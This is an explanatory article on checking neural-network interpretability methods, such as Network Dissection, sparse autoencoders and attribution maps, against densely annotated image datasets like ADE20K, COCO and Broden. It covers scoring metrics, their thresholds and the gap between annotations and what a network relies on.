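# Human-annotated datasets as ground truth for testing interpretability methods

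## What dense annotations record and what interpretability methods claim

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through many layers of arithmetic. Each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Any meaning an activation has comes from training, not from an engineer's decision. Interpretability research tries to recover these meanings and to identify which parts of an input drove a particular output.

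Interpretability methods' answers are harder to check than to produce, because usually nobody has an independent record of what the network does. Researchers often check them against a record of the input instead. Some datasets are densely annotated, which means people have labelled nearly every region or attribute of every image, rather than giving the whole picture one label such as "kitchen". If a method identifies part of a network as a bed detector, a researcher can check whether that part becomes active where the annotators marked beds.

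### Looking inside the network, and looking at the input

Concept detection is the search for something inside a network that responds to a property people have a name for. It may be a single unit, meaning one neuron or one channel of a convolutional network (a small filter that sweeps across the whole image), or a direction, meaning a weighted mix of many units. Researchers often find directions by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a labelled property, such as whether a photographed bird has a striped belly, from the network's activations. Training a probe requires labels, so it can only find properties that somebody has already thought of.

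A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels in training. It is a second network, which researchers train to rewrite the activations of the first as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Let $\mathbf{x}$ be a vector of $n$ activations. The encoder turns it into $m$ latent activations $\mathbf{z}$, with $m$ usually much larger than $n$, and the decoder rebuilds $\mathbf{x}$ from those:

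$$\mathbf{z} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so each latent is either off or on to some degree. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one latent's direction, and the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ adds up the directions of the latents that are on. Training lowers $\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda\|\mathbf{z}\|_1$. The first term measures reconstruction error, and the second penalizes total latent activity so that few latents stay on for any one input. The motivation for this design is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by storing them as directions, only a few of which are active at a time (Korznikov, Galichin and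 colleagues, 2026, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*).

An SAE can also locate features within an image. In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) cut each image into 256 patches and trained an SAE with 16,384 latents on DINOv3, a vision network. Each latent has an activation for every patch, and these activations form a coarse map that a researcher can lay over labelled regions.

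Attribution maps, also called saliency maps, are narrower in scope because each explains one prediction on one input. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, define an attribution as a vector $\phi(f, x)$ that divides credit for the prediction $f(x)$ among the parts of the input $x$. For an image, this can mean one score per pixel. Some methods take the derivative of the output with respect to each pixel. Integrated Gradients adds up such derivatives along a path from a reference image, often an all-black one, to the real image. Others mask regions and record how much the output changes. Each method depends on some choice, such as what to substitute for a "missing" pixel, and Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. They also distinguish attribution from causal effect. Most attribution scores match the result of an actual intervention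 on the input only under further assumptions, which researchers rarely state.

### Why researchers turned to labels

Nobody has a list of the features that a trained network uses. For language models, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) note in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* that there is no ground-truth set of features that a good sparse autoencoder (SAE) should recover, and so no "gold-standard dictionary" to compare new ones with. Korznikov and colleagues (2026) describe the same gap. SAE researchers have relied on proxies such as reconstruction error, but these can mislead. Korznikov and colleagues found in synthetic data that an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well while missing most of the true features.

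For attribution maps, the gap appears as disagreement between methods. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They think it usually makes no sense to ask which of two such maps is correct, because each follows from its own assumptions. But a practitioner with two conflicting heat maps of the same X-ray still has to choose between them.

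Human labels seemed to offer an independent test of interpretability methods. Computer-vision researchers had already collected them to train and grade object recognizers, without using any interpretability method. An experimenter can also withhold the labels from the method until evaluation. Beattie and colleagues trained their SAE on activations from ImageNet, a very large set of photographs with one label each, and used region labels from a different dataset only at evaluation. Any agreement they found between the SAE and the region labels therefore did not come from training on those labels.

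### What the annotators wrote down

ADE20K comes closest to the ideal of labelling everything. *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) describes about 25,000 images of everyday scenes in which every pixel has a label. One expert annotator outlined and named each object, many of the objects' parts, and sometimes parts of those parts, such as the rim of a car's wheel. The average image contains 19.5 object instances from 10.5 classes. The dataset has 3,169 classes in total, and Zhou and colleagues built a benchmark from the 150 that cover the most pixels. ADE20K also supplies part of Broden, a pooled collection of labelled images for scoring network units.

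Zhou and colleagues tested how stable these labels were by having the same annotator relabel 61 images six months later. On average, 82.4% of the pixels got the same label. The differences split about evenly between boundaries drawn differently, objects given a different name ("truck" instead of "car"), and objects labeled in only one of the two versions. Two outside annotators, working on 20 images, differed from the expert on 58.5% and 75% of pixels. So a detector that differs from an ADE20K mask on a tenth of the pixels may do no worse than the person who drew the mask.

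The standard bird dataset, CUB, has a different kind of label. For *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, Wah, Branson and colleagues collected 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Each photograph has a bounding box, the positions of 15 body parts, and yes-or-no values for 312 attributes in 28 groups, such as belly colour, which has 15 options. Each part position is a single point, the median of five crowd workers' clicks, and attributes have no outlines. For a striped belly, CUB therefore records a "yes" and a point on the belly, but not which pixels are striped. Wah and colleagues note that part and attribute labels are more error-prone and subjective than species labels. Caltech, which hosts the dataset, warns that its images overlap with ImageNet, so a network pretrained on ImageNet may already have been trained on some of the test images.

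COCO contains crowded everyday photographs, and its annotators outlined each object separately, so two overlapping dogs have two masks. *Microsoft COCO* (Lin, Maire and colleagues, 2014) reports an average of 7.7 instances and 3.5 categories per image. Lin and colleagues chose 91 categories, 80 of which have masks in the 2014 release. They deliberately included only "things" with clear boundaries and left out "stuff" such as sky, street and grass, so many pixels have no label even though they show something. A unit that reliably responds to grass therefore matches no COCO label. Where a photograph held more than ten to fifteen objects of one category, workers marked the rest as a single "crowd" region. Lin and colleagues also found that dedicated experts often disagreed about whether an object was present.

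Annotations in medical imaging are usually much sparser. A radiologist traces the boundary of each abnormality on a chest X-ray, such as a nodule or a pocket of fluid, and the area inside becomes the mask for that finding. The ribs, the heart and any text printed on the film mostly stay unlabelled. The mask records where an expert sees disease, but a network might have learned to use features outside it.

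### Putting a number on agreement

Scoring usually means comparing the cases where a latent, unit or map is "on" with the cases where annotators marked the property. For example, 50 of 1,000 bird photographs might show a striped belly, while a latent is active on 40 photographs, 30 of which show one.

- Precision is the share of active cases that have the label: 30/40 = 0.75.
- Recall is the share of labelled cases on which the latent is active: 30/50 = 0.60.
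- F1 combines the two as $2PR/(P+R)$, here 0.67, and is high only when both are high.
- Intersection over union (IoU) is the overlap divided by everything in either set: 30/(40 + 50 − 30) = 0.50.

The same arithmetic works with pixels in place of photographs, and that is where IoU mostly appears.

All four numbers depend on the threshold the experimenter sets between on and off. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, count a latent as on whenever its activation exceeds zero. Karvonen and colleagues try ten thresholds, from zero to 90% of the latent's maximum, and keep the best. For attribution maps, Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, blur the map and keep its highest-valued pixels, as many as the target object has. They treat an IoU above 0.5 as a pass and call that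 lenient. For two regions of equal area, a pass requires more than two thirds of each region's pixels to overlap.

The scores also depend on how common the property is. If half of all photographs have the property, a latent that is on for every photograph has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. Its F1 is 0.67, the same as that of the fairly selective latent in the example above. A raw score means little without the same score for a random baseline, such as an untrained network.

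### Four claims that one label might seem to support

A researcher who reports a good match between a latent and "striped belly" could mean several things by it, and they need different evidence.

| Claim | In the striped-belly case | What tests it directly |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | The bird in this photograph has a striped belly | The annotation |
| Readability | The activations carry enough information to tell striped from plain | A probe, scored on images it did not train on |
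| Representation | One particular latent stands for striped bellies | Images that differ only in the belly, with the latent's response to each |
| Reliance | The network's species prediction depends on the stripes | An intervention on the image or on the activations, with the change in output |

The annotation alone can establish only presence, subject to the annotators' errors. Establishing readability also requires the network's activations. A successful probe shows that the information can be extracted from them, but later layers may not use it. The probe may also have detected a correlated feature instead. If striped bellies occur mainly in a few species, a probe that recognizes those species by their heads will score well on bellies.

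Claims about what a latent represents have the same weakness. Klotz and colleagues point out that a latent can correlate with an attribute through co-occurrence or background cues without encoding it. A latent for reeds would match "striped belly" well if the striped birds in the dataset happened to live in marshes. Scores can also be misleadingly low, because SAEs often show feature splitting, in which several latents share what people regard as one concept. In Klotz and colleagues' example, one latent responds to stripes and another to the belly region. Neither scores well alone, although together they fully encode the attribute. A low score for the best single latent is therefore weak evidence that the SAE missed the attribute.

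Reliance is the furthest from anything an annotator can see, as an example from Kim and colleagues shows. A classifier may label a photograph "baseball bat" because it detects a hitter and a glove, without using the pixels of the bat. The correct attribution map for this classifier highlights the hitter and the glove. That map fails when scored against an annotator's outline of the bat, while a map that covers the bat passes despite misdescribing the network. Kim and colleagues call the outline the *expected* attribution, as opposed to the *ground-truth* attribution, and object that the usual test confounds the correctness of the explanation with the correctness of the model. High accuracy on test images doesn't solve the problem, because spurious correlations in a dataset can let a model reach right answers for the wrong reasons. People want attribution maps partly to catch such models,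 but the test penalizes correct maps in those cases. Kim and colleagues responded with a benchmark called SMERF, for which they trained models whose reasoning they controlled.

The bat's outline is *input ground truth*, a record of what is present in the input and where, made by annotators or computed by a rule. The hitter and the glove are *model ground truth*, which is what the network represents or relies on. Researchers have model ground truth only when they have built the mechanism into the network, or trained it in and then verified that the network learned it.

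### Faithful or merely plausible

A similar distinction applies to explanations, which are faithful if they agree with what the model relies on and plausible if they agree with what a person expects. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that researchers often conflate the two, and that this carries real risks. For example, a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend may be worse off with a convincing but unfaithful explanation than with none. The paper's guidelines exclude human judgement of explanations from any test of faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would not need it. The guidelines also exclude human gold labels, because these reflect what a model *should* do, whereas an explanation method has to work on a model's mistakes too.

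Taken strictly, that definition rules out most of the tests that use segmented scenes and outlined lesions. Klotz and colleagues instead define interpretability as the degree to which SAE features align with concepts that people understand, which would make human annotations the proper standard. They also add pairs of images that differ in one attribute, because a match by itself is only a correlation.

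The two positions conflict less than they seem to because they concern different claims. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection is about what a model relies on, so it applies most strongly to attribution maps. Concept detection can aim only to find which latents track which nameable properties, and the labels are legitimate evidence for that. It is useful to know that a latent tracks striped bellies across thousands of photographs, even if the network doesn't use the stripes to predict species. But an attribution map that highlights the belly for that prediction is wrong, however well it fits the annotation.

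## Comparing network units with segmentation masks

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) is perhaps the earliest automated method for naming the individual units of a vision network, and it depends entirely on dense annotation. It treats each unit as an image segmenter. The method runs a trained convolutional network on labelled photographs, marks where a unit responds most strongly, and finds the concept whose annotated regions best overlap those places. A unit that responds mainly where annotators marked lamps is named "lamp". Because the method trains no additional model, a good match can't come from a probe that learned the concept from the labels.

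### From labelled pixels to a named unit

The labels come from Broden, the "Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset", which Bau and colleagues assembled from existing collections.

| Label type | Classes | Source | Average images per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | ADE20K | 38 |
| Object | 584 | ADE20K, Pascal-Context | 491 |
| Part | 234 | ADE20K, Pascal-Part | 854 |
| Material | 32 | OpenSurfaces | 1,703 |
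| Texture | 47 | Describable Textures Dataset | 140 |
| Colour | 11 | Computed by rule | 59,250 |

Object, part and material labels mostly apply to outlined regions of an image. Scene and texture labels apply to whole images, so the mask for a kitchen is the entire photograph. A program assigned one of eleven common colour names to every pixel. Bau and colleagues merged synonyms across the collections, ignored distinctions such as "left" and "top", and kept only labels with at least ten images. A pixel can have several labels. For example, a black pixel on a cat's left front leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

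The classes in the table add up to 1,376, but Bau and colleagues describe 1,197 segmentation tasks. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer account of the same method, gives the same counts and the same total of 1,197. Double counting probably explains the difference. In the code that Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) released, one label can belong to several categories. For example, "door" might be both an object in a room and a part of a car. The smaller figure would then be the number of distinct labels.

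To score unit $k$, Bau and colleagues record its activation $a_k$ at every location in every Broden image and choose a threshold $T_k$ that only 0.5% of those activations exceed:

$$P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005$$

Every unit has its own threshold, so units with generally weak and generally strong activations end up active at the same share of locations. The activation map is much coarser than the photograph. In AlexNet, an early image classifier, the last convolutional layer has a grid of only 13 by 13 positions. Bau and colleagues therefore enlarge the map to the size of the annotation by bilinear interpolation, which fills in values between neighbouring positions. Pixels at or above $T_k$ form the unit's mask $M_k(x)$ for image $x$. If $L_c(x)$ is the annotated mask for concept $c$, the score is an IoU over the whole dataset:

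$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

Large regions count more than small ones because the sums are computed before the division. The sums exclude images with no label of the relevant type, since a texture photograph without object labels can't show whether a unit detects lamps.

A unit counts as a detector if its best concept scores above 0.04, far below the 0.5 that Kim and colleagues called lenient for attribution maps. Typical scores are also low. MIT CSAIL's results page for one layer, *102/256 units covering 64 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*, lists a car unit at 0.19, a grass unit at 0.13 and several tree units at 0.05 or 0.06. Bau and colleagues summarize a layer by its number of *unique detectors*, the number of different concepts its units match. They report that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but not the ranking of the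 networks.

### What the fixed threshold implies

Part of the reason for such low scores is arithmetic. Suppose a unit is active on a share $q$ of the pixels and a concept covers a share $p$. Their overlap can't be larger than the smaller of the two regions, and their union can't be smaller than the larger one. So

$$\mathrm{IoU} \le \frac{\min(p,q)}{\max(p,q)}$$

With $q = 0.005$, a concept can score 1 only if it covers exactly 0.5% of the pixels. A concept that covers more than $0.005/0.04 = 12.5\%$ can't reach 0.04 even if every active pixel falls on it. A concept that covers less than 0.02% can't reach 0.04 either, because the unit's active area is too large.

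The overlap needed to reach the cut-off also depends on the concept's size. If the overlap covers a share $i$ of all pixels, then $\mathrm{IoU} = i/(p+q-i)$, and a score of 0.04 requires $i = 0.04(p+q)/1.04$. Dividing by $q$ gives the share of the unit's active pixels that must lie on the concept.

| Share of pixels the concept covers | Highest possible IoU | Active pixels that must lie on the concept to reach 0.04 |
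|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.02 | Out of reach |
| 0.5% | 1.00 | 8% |
| 1% | 0.50 | 12% |
| 5% | 0.10 | 42% |
| 10% | 0.05 | 81% |
| 20% | 0.025 | Out of reach |

A "detector" for a concept that covers 1% of the pixels may therefore have 88% of its active pixels outside the concept. That is still much better than chance, because a unit with no relation to the concept would have an expected overlap of $pq$, which gives an IoU below 0.005 for any $p$. The cut-off is at least eight times that level. A match at 0.04 is good evidence that the unit and concept are associated, but weak evidence that the concept's name describes the unit.

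These limits assume that the unit is active on 0.5% of the scored pixels. Bau and colleagues set the threshold on all of Broden, but their code counts a unit's activity only on images that have a label of the relevant type. A unit that responds to woven surfaces is probably active on much more than 0.5% of the texture photographs, which changes the limit for textures. Interpolation also changes the share slightly, because the threshold is computed from the coarse map but applied to the enlarged one. MIT CSAIL's *76/384 units covering 30 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*, which gives the results for another layer, allows a rough check. Its highest-scoring sky unit has an IoU of 0.06, so either sky covers no more than about 8% of the scored pixels or that unit is active on more than 0.5% of them.

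The assumption should hold best for colours, since nearly all images have colour labels. Each pixel is given one of eleven colour names, so the average colour covers 9% of pixels and can score at most about 0.055. A colour that covers more than an eighth of Broden can't have a detector, however closely a unit follows it. A low count of colour detectors may therefore be partly due to the threshold as well as the network.

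### What human raters accepted

Bau and colleagues asked crowd workers to check the names given to units in an AlexNet trained on Places205, a set of 2.4 million photographs of 205 kinds of scene. The workers saw 15 images with a unit's most active regions highlighted and said whether a phrase described most of those regions. The comparison covered only units for which people had already found a valid description. A second group of workers rated those human descriptions, which gives a ceiling for the automatic ones.

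| Layer | Units people could describe | Human descriptions accepted | Network Dissection labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The method works best in the last layer, where units tend to respond to objects. Bau and colleagues attribute the poor result at conv1 to Broden's vocabulary, because its colours and textures fit only a minority of the units there. Zhou and colleagues break the results down by type and find that labels for texture units are still weak at conv5, where raters accepted only 39% of them, compared with 75% of the labels for object units. Raters accepted 96% of the descriptions people wrote for those texture units, so the units were not especially hard to describe.

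In this validation, raters saw only the regions where a unit responded most. They could judge whether those regions showed lamps, but not whether the unit also responded to the other lamps in the dataset. They would therefore accept the label "lamp" for a unit that responds only to bedside lamps.

Bau and colleagues also dissected a network trained to add colour to black-and-white photographs. Because its input images contained no colour, it was not expected to develop colour detectors, and the method found almost none. This check needs no raters because the expected result follows from how the network was trained, but it covers only one kind of label on one network.

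### Rotating a layer

There are more than a thousand concepts, so perhaps almost any pattern of activity would match one. Earlier work had found no difference in interpretability between single units and random combinations of units. Bau and colleagues tested this by rotating a layer. At each location, conv5 of AlexNet produces a vector $f(x)$ of 256 activations, one per unit. They multiplied this vector by a random rotation matrix $Q$, so that each new "unit" was a weighted mix of all the old ones, and dissected the result.

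The rotation loses no information. If $g$ stands for the rest of the network, a network that first applies $Q^T$ undoes the rotation and gives the same outputs:

$$g(Q^T Q f(x)) = g(f(x))$$

Yet fully rotating the activations reduced the number of unique detectors by 80%, and smaller rotations reduced it less. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on objects, and the number fell in both. When they retrained the upper layers, accuracy was 51.7% with rotated activations and 51.9% with unrotated ones, so those layers could learn about as well from either.

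The experiment is fairly good evidence that the matches are not all due to chance. The rotated layer is a random baseline that contains the same information as the original and is tested against the same concepts, but it has only about a fifth as many unique detectors. Something about training aligns concepts with individual units. The rotated layer also shows how many matches arbitrary directions can produce, so 50 unique detectors in the original layer are stronger evidence of alignment if the rotated layer has 10 than if it has 40.

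The rotation experiment measures only the total number of detectors, so it doesn't show that any particular unit's label is correct. It also doesn't show that single units are the best place to look for concepts. Random directions are a weak baseline, and a deliberate search, such as training a sparse autoencoder (SAE), might find combinations of units that match concepts better than any single unit does. Nor does the experiment show whether the network uses its lamp unit to recognize bedrooms. If anything, it gives a reason to doubt that inference, because two networks with identical outputs on every image can differ by 80% in their number of detectors. That number therefore can't measure what a network has learned or how it behaves.

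Batch normalization, a training technique that rescales activations within each layer, may have a similar effect. An AlexNet trained with it had far fewer detectors than the standard version, although its accuracy was slightly higher (50.5% against 50.0%). Bau and colleagues suspect that the rescaling lets a network rotate its representations freely during training.

Differences in size also complicate comparisons between networks. When Bau and colleagues widened AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 units, many more unique detectors appeared, though accuracy was similar. Zhou and colleagues found that ResNet had the most unique detectors of the architectures they tested, but VGG had the most per unit.

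### The same unit with different labels

Broden pools several collections, and a unit's name depends on which of them a researcher uses. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, took a single scene classifier and ran Network Dissection on it twice, once with Broden's ADE20K images and once with its Pascal images. Of 123 units that they labelled both ways, 60 got very different names. Some changes were harmless, such as "plant" becoming "potted plant". Others were not:

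| Unit | Label with ADE20K | Label with Pascal | IoU with ADE20K | IoU with Pascal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | plant | potted plant | 0.082 | 0.194 |
| 185 | chair | horse | 0.077 | 0.153 |
| 239 | pool table | horse | 0.069 | 0.171 |
| 384 | washer | bicycle | 0.043 | 0.201 |
| 446 | pool table | television | 0.193 | 0.086 |

All ten of these scores pass the 0.04 cut-off. Unit 239 might respond to both pool tables and horses, since many units respond to several unrelated things, but when Ramaswamy and colleagues checked each unit against the concept from the other dataset, the score was usually below 0.04. Perhaps the unit responds to something that neither dataset names, such as a large dark shape against green, and the label from each dataset is just the closest one available. Testing this would require changing the shape and the background separately, which neither set of masks allows.

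The datasets also differ in how often each concept appears. Dogs appear in 12.0% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20K images. Given the IoU limit above, such a difference can change a concept's score even if the unit behaves identically.

Directions are no more stable across datasets than units are. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained linear classifiers for 32 concepts on each dataset and compared the resulting directions in the network's activations. The classifiers detected their concepts well, but the two directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.1, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend choosing labelled images that resemble the network's training data. This should make the names more relevant to the network's usual inputs, but it doesn't determine which name is right when two suitable datasets give different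 ones.

Another line of work, Concept Induction, replaces the masks with lists of the objects in each image. In *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2026) trained a classifier on ten scene categories from SUN2012, another annotated scene collection. For each of the 64 units in a late layer, they compared images that produced at least 80% of the unit's maximum activation with images that produced at most 20%. A logic program then searched a concept hierarchy derived from Wikipedia for a description that fitted the first group but not the second.

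Sen Sarma and colleagues then tested each description on new pictures from Google Images, and confirmed it if at least 80% of the pictures activated the unit. They confirmed descriptions for 32 of the 64 units, compared with 19 in the earlier study on ADE20K. The two studies also used different networks, InceptionV3 for SUN2012 and ResNet50V2 for ADE20K, so the difference doesn't show that SUN2012 has better labels.

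Testing a name on fresh images is better than scoring it on the images that suggested it, but the 80% rule measures only how often a concept activates the unit. *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (2024) likewise describes the labelled units from the ADE20K study as having high recall for their concepts, but a unit that responds to nearly everything would also have high recall. Sen Sarma and colleagues therefore compared activations on matching and non-matching pictures, and 29 of the 32 units showed a significant difference. The "crosswalk" unit had a median activation of 3.20 on crosswalks and zero on other pictures. One of the two "cars" units had passed the 80% rule with 97.5%, but its medians were 1.58 on cars and 1.03 on other pictures, which was not a significant difference.

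### Which scores can tell a good name from a bad one

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) studied this problem for 18 scores used to judge descriptions of units. Their example is a unit that responds to pets. Of six test pictures, it is active on the two dogs and the cat but not on the bear, the monkey or the flamingo.

| Description | Active pictures that fit it | Fitting pictures that are active | IoU |
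|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first score can't separate "pet" from the overly general "animal", and the second can't separate it from the overly specific "dog" and "cat". IoU picks out the right answer. (Oikarinen and colleagues call the first score recall and the second precision, because they treat the description as a prediction of the unit's activity. Under the definitions given earlier, where the unit predicts the label, the names are the other way round.)

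Oikarinen and colleagues generalize the example with two sanity checks. One removes half of a concept's labels at random, which imitates a description that is too specific, and the other adds extra labels, which imitates one that is too general. A sound score should fall in both cases. Only five of the 18 scores passed: IoU, F1, Pearson correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve. They present passing the checks as necessary but not sufficient for a score to be reliable.

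Network Dissection's own score passes, but the human evaluation that supported it fails. The evaluation showed raters only the most active regions, which corresponds to the first column of the table, so a label that was too general could easily pass.

IoU's good result in the pet example depends on "active" covering everything the unit responds to, but Network Dissection looks only at the top 0.5% of activations. If a unit responds to all sky but most strongly to bright cloud, its mask may fit a "cloud" label much better than a "sky" label, in which case the method will choose the narrower name. Some later methods address this. Clustered Compositional Explanations, for example, divides a unit's activations into five ranges and describes each separately.

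In a second study, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) applied correlation, one of the five sound scores, to human judgements. A version appeared in 2026 at CVPR, a computer-vision conference, as *Beyond Top Activations*. Correlation requires a judgement on every image, including those where the unit is inactive. With three raters, this would cost about $600 for each pair of unit and description. The researchers cut the cost of the whole study from $108,000 to $720 by choosing the most informative images and combining ratings statistically.

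The study compared five labelling methods on two vision models. Linear Explanations did best overall. It can describe a unit as a weighted sum of concepts, such as three parts dog and two parts cat, but the raters judged a version limited to one concept per unit. Network Dissection was not among the five, so the study doesn't show how its labels would rank.

### Missing concepts and disputed labels

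Bau and colleagues note that a unit scores badly if it matches a concept that people understand but Broden lacks. A low score therefore doesn't make a unit meaningless. A unit can also get a decent score under the wrong label. In one AlexNet layer, people described a unit as detecting horizontal lines, while the nearest Broden label was "crosswalk". In GoogLeNet, another image classifier, a unit labelled "dog" with an IoU of 0.152 responded to horses as well as dogs, and one labelled "airplane" with an IoU of 0.144 responded to white ellipsoids as well as jets. Both scores are more than three times the cut-off.

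Compositional Explanations extends Network Dissection by allowing logical combinations of labels, such as "cat OR dog". This helps when a unit responds to several labelled things, but no combination will produce "white ellipsoid" if nobody annotated shapes.

Researchers still accept these limits because they have nothing better. In *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025) find directions in vision networks without labels and then name them with Network Dissection. They call this a best-effort approach and acknowledge that the limits of the annotations may count against directions found without supervision. A method would get no credit for finding a concept that the annotations don't include.

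The labels that do exist contain errors. Redrawn boundaries probably affect unit scores least of the three kinds of disagreement in ADE20K's relabelling test. Two outlines of equal area that share 90% of their pixels have an IoU of 0.82, so redrawing an edge can't account for unit scores of 0.05 or 0.10. Inconsistent names matter more. If the annotator calls similar vehicles "car" on one day and "truck" on another, a unit that responds to all of them matches neither label well. Omissions can be worse still. If annotators marked only half of the lamp pixels, a perfect lamp unit would score 0.5. These omissions act like the random deletions in the missing-labels check. The sensitivity to missing labels that makes IoU a sound score also makes it penalize a unit for what annotators left out.

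Crowd ratings also contain errors. On five units with clear concepts, such as "lizard", the second study by Oikarinen and colleagues found that crowd workers disagreed with the dataset's labels about 13% of the time. This is a serious problem for rare concepts. If 100 of 10,000 pictures show a lizard, one rater with this error rate would correctly mark 87 of them and wrongly mark 1,287 others. About 94% of the "lizard" answers would be false. Using several raters per picture reduces the problem, so the study combined their answers by Bayes' rule, with a prior that most concepts are absent from most pictures.

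### Removing the units

Even if a unit matches a mask perfectly, the rest of the network may not depend on that unit. Doumanoglou and colleagues make the same distinction for directions. They use one direction to detect where a concept is present, and change a second, usually different one to see how the prediction responds. Segmentation masks can test only the direction used for detection.

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, dissected a scene classifier and then tested which units it relied on by setting their activations to zero. For each scene class, they ranked the units by how much accuracy on that class fell without them. Removing the 20 most important units for "ski resort", out of 512 in the layer, brought accuracy on that class close to chance and barely affected the other classes. The most important units for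 ski resorts included some labelled as things such as snow and mountains. Units that mattered to many classes tended to match their labels better than units that mattered to few.

The same researchers also studied a network that generates pictures, where the effect of removing units is directly visible. When they switched off units that matched trees, trees disappeared from the generated outdoor scenes and most of the rest stayed in place. This is much stronger evidence for the label "tree" than overlap alone, because the label could be used to predict what would disappear.

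For the classifier, the researchers chose units by their measured effect on accuracy, then used the annotations to describe what those units respond to. A high IoU would not have been enough to choose them, because a unit can closely match the annotations for "snow" and still have little influence on whether the network classifies an image as "ski resort".

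## Comparing sparse autoencoder features with annotated and edited images

Network Dissection names only the units a network already has. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) adds thousands of new directions, which researchers check against the same kinds of dense annotation. Some researchers now also edit photographs to change one annotated thing while keeping the rest the same, which tests more than the overlap between features and annotations.

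### Rediscovering the classes of ADE20K

Beattie and colleagues tested whether the latents of their DINOv3 SAE, which was trained without region labels, match ADE20K's classes. The annotators' masks give every image patch a class. For each latent and class, the researchers fitted a logistic regression that predicts the class from that latent's activation alone. They then used the latent with the lowest loss to represent each class in the results.

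Their main score is average precision, the area under the precision-recall curve when all patches are ranked by the regression's output. A perfect latent scores 1, and a random ranking scores roughly the class's share of the patches. For a class that covers 1% of patches, a score of 0.3 is therefore about thirty times chance. Coverage is the share of classes whose best latent scores at least 0.3.

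The comparison included two older ways of breaking activations into parts. K-means sorts patches into clusters, here 16,384, and each cluster acts as a latent that is active for the patches in it. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the activations vary most, here 256. The comparison also included a Matryoshka SAE, which trains nested dictionaries together so that the first few latents must give a rough reconstruction by themselves. This is meant to keep general concepts from splitting into many narrow latents.

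| Method | Mean average precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| k-means | 0.031 | 0.026 |
| PCA | 0.093 | 0.079 |
| SAE | 0.313 | 0.417 |
| Matryoshka SAE | 0.319 | 0.450 |

Beattie and colleagues counted 151 classes, so the Matryoshka SAE covers about 68 of them, PCA 12 and k-means 4. These figures come from the paper's first version, published in November 2025. A later version gives lower figures for the plain SAE (0.224 and 0.264) but the same ones for k-means and PCA. This makes it unclear how much the Matryoshka objective helps, but the plain SAE scores well above PCA in both versions.

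The Matryoshka SAE would have ranked last by reconstruction error. Its normalized error on ADE20K was 0.70, where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than always guessing the mean activation. K-means had an error of 0.62, PCA 0.35, and the plain SAE of the later version 0.21. Lower error also did not mean higher mean average precision across layers. A Matryoshka SAE on layer 14 of DINOv3 had an error of 0.25 and a mean average precision of 0.076, while one on layer 24 had an error of 0.70 and a mean average precision of 0.319.

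Sparsity explains part of this. The Matryoshka SAE used 6.5 latents per patch on average and the plain SAE 379, and it is harder to rebuild an activation vector from fewer pieces. But there is also a more basic reason, which is that the error depends only on what the pieces add up to. PCA is the clearest case. If the columns of $U$ are its 256 directions, PCA rebuilds a centred activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ as $UU^T\mathbf{x}$. Now rotate those directions among themselves with any rotation matrix $Q$:

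$$(UQ)(UQ)^T = UQQ^TU^T = UU^T$$

The reconstruction is identical, but the new directions may match different concepts or none, as in the rotated layer of AlexNet.

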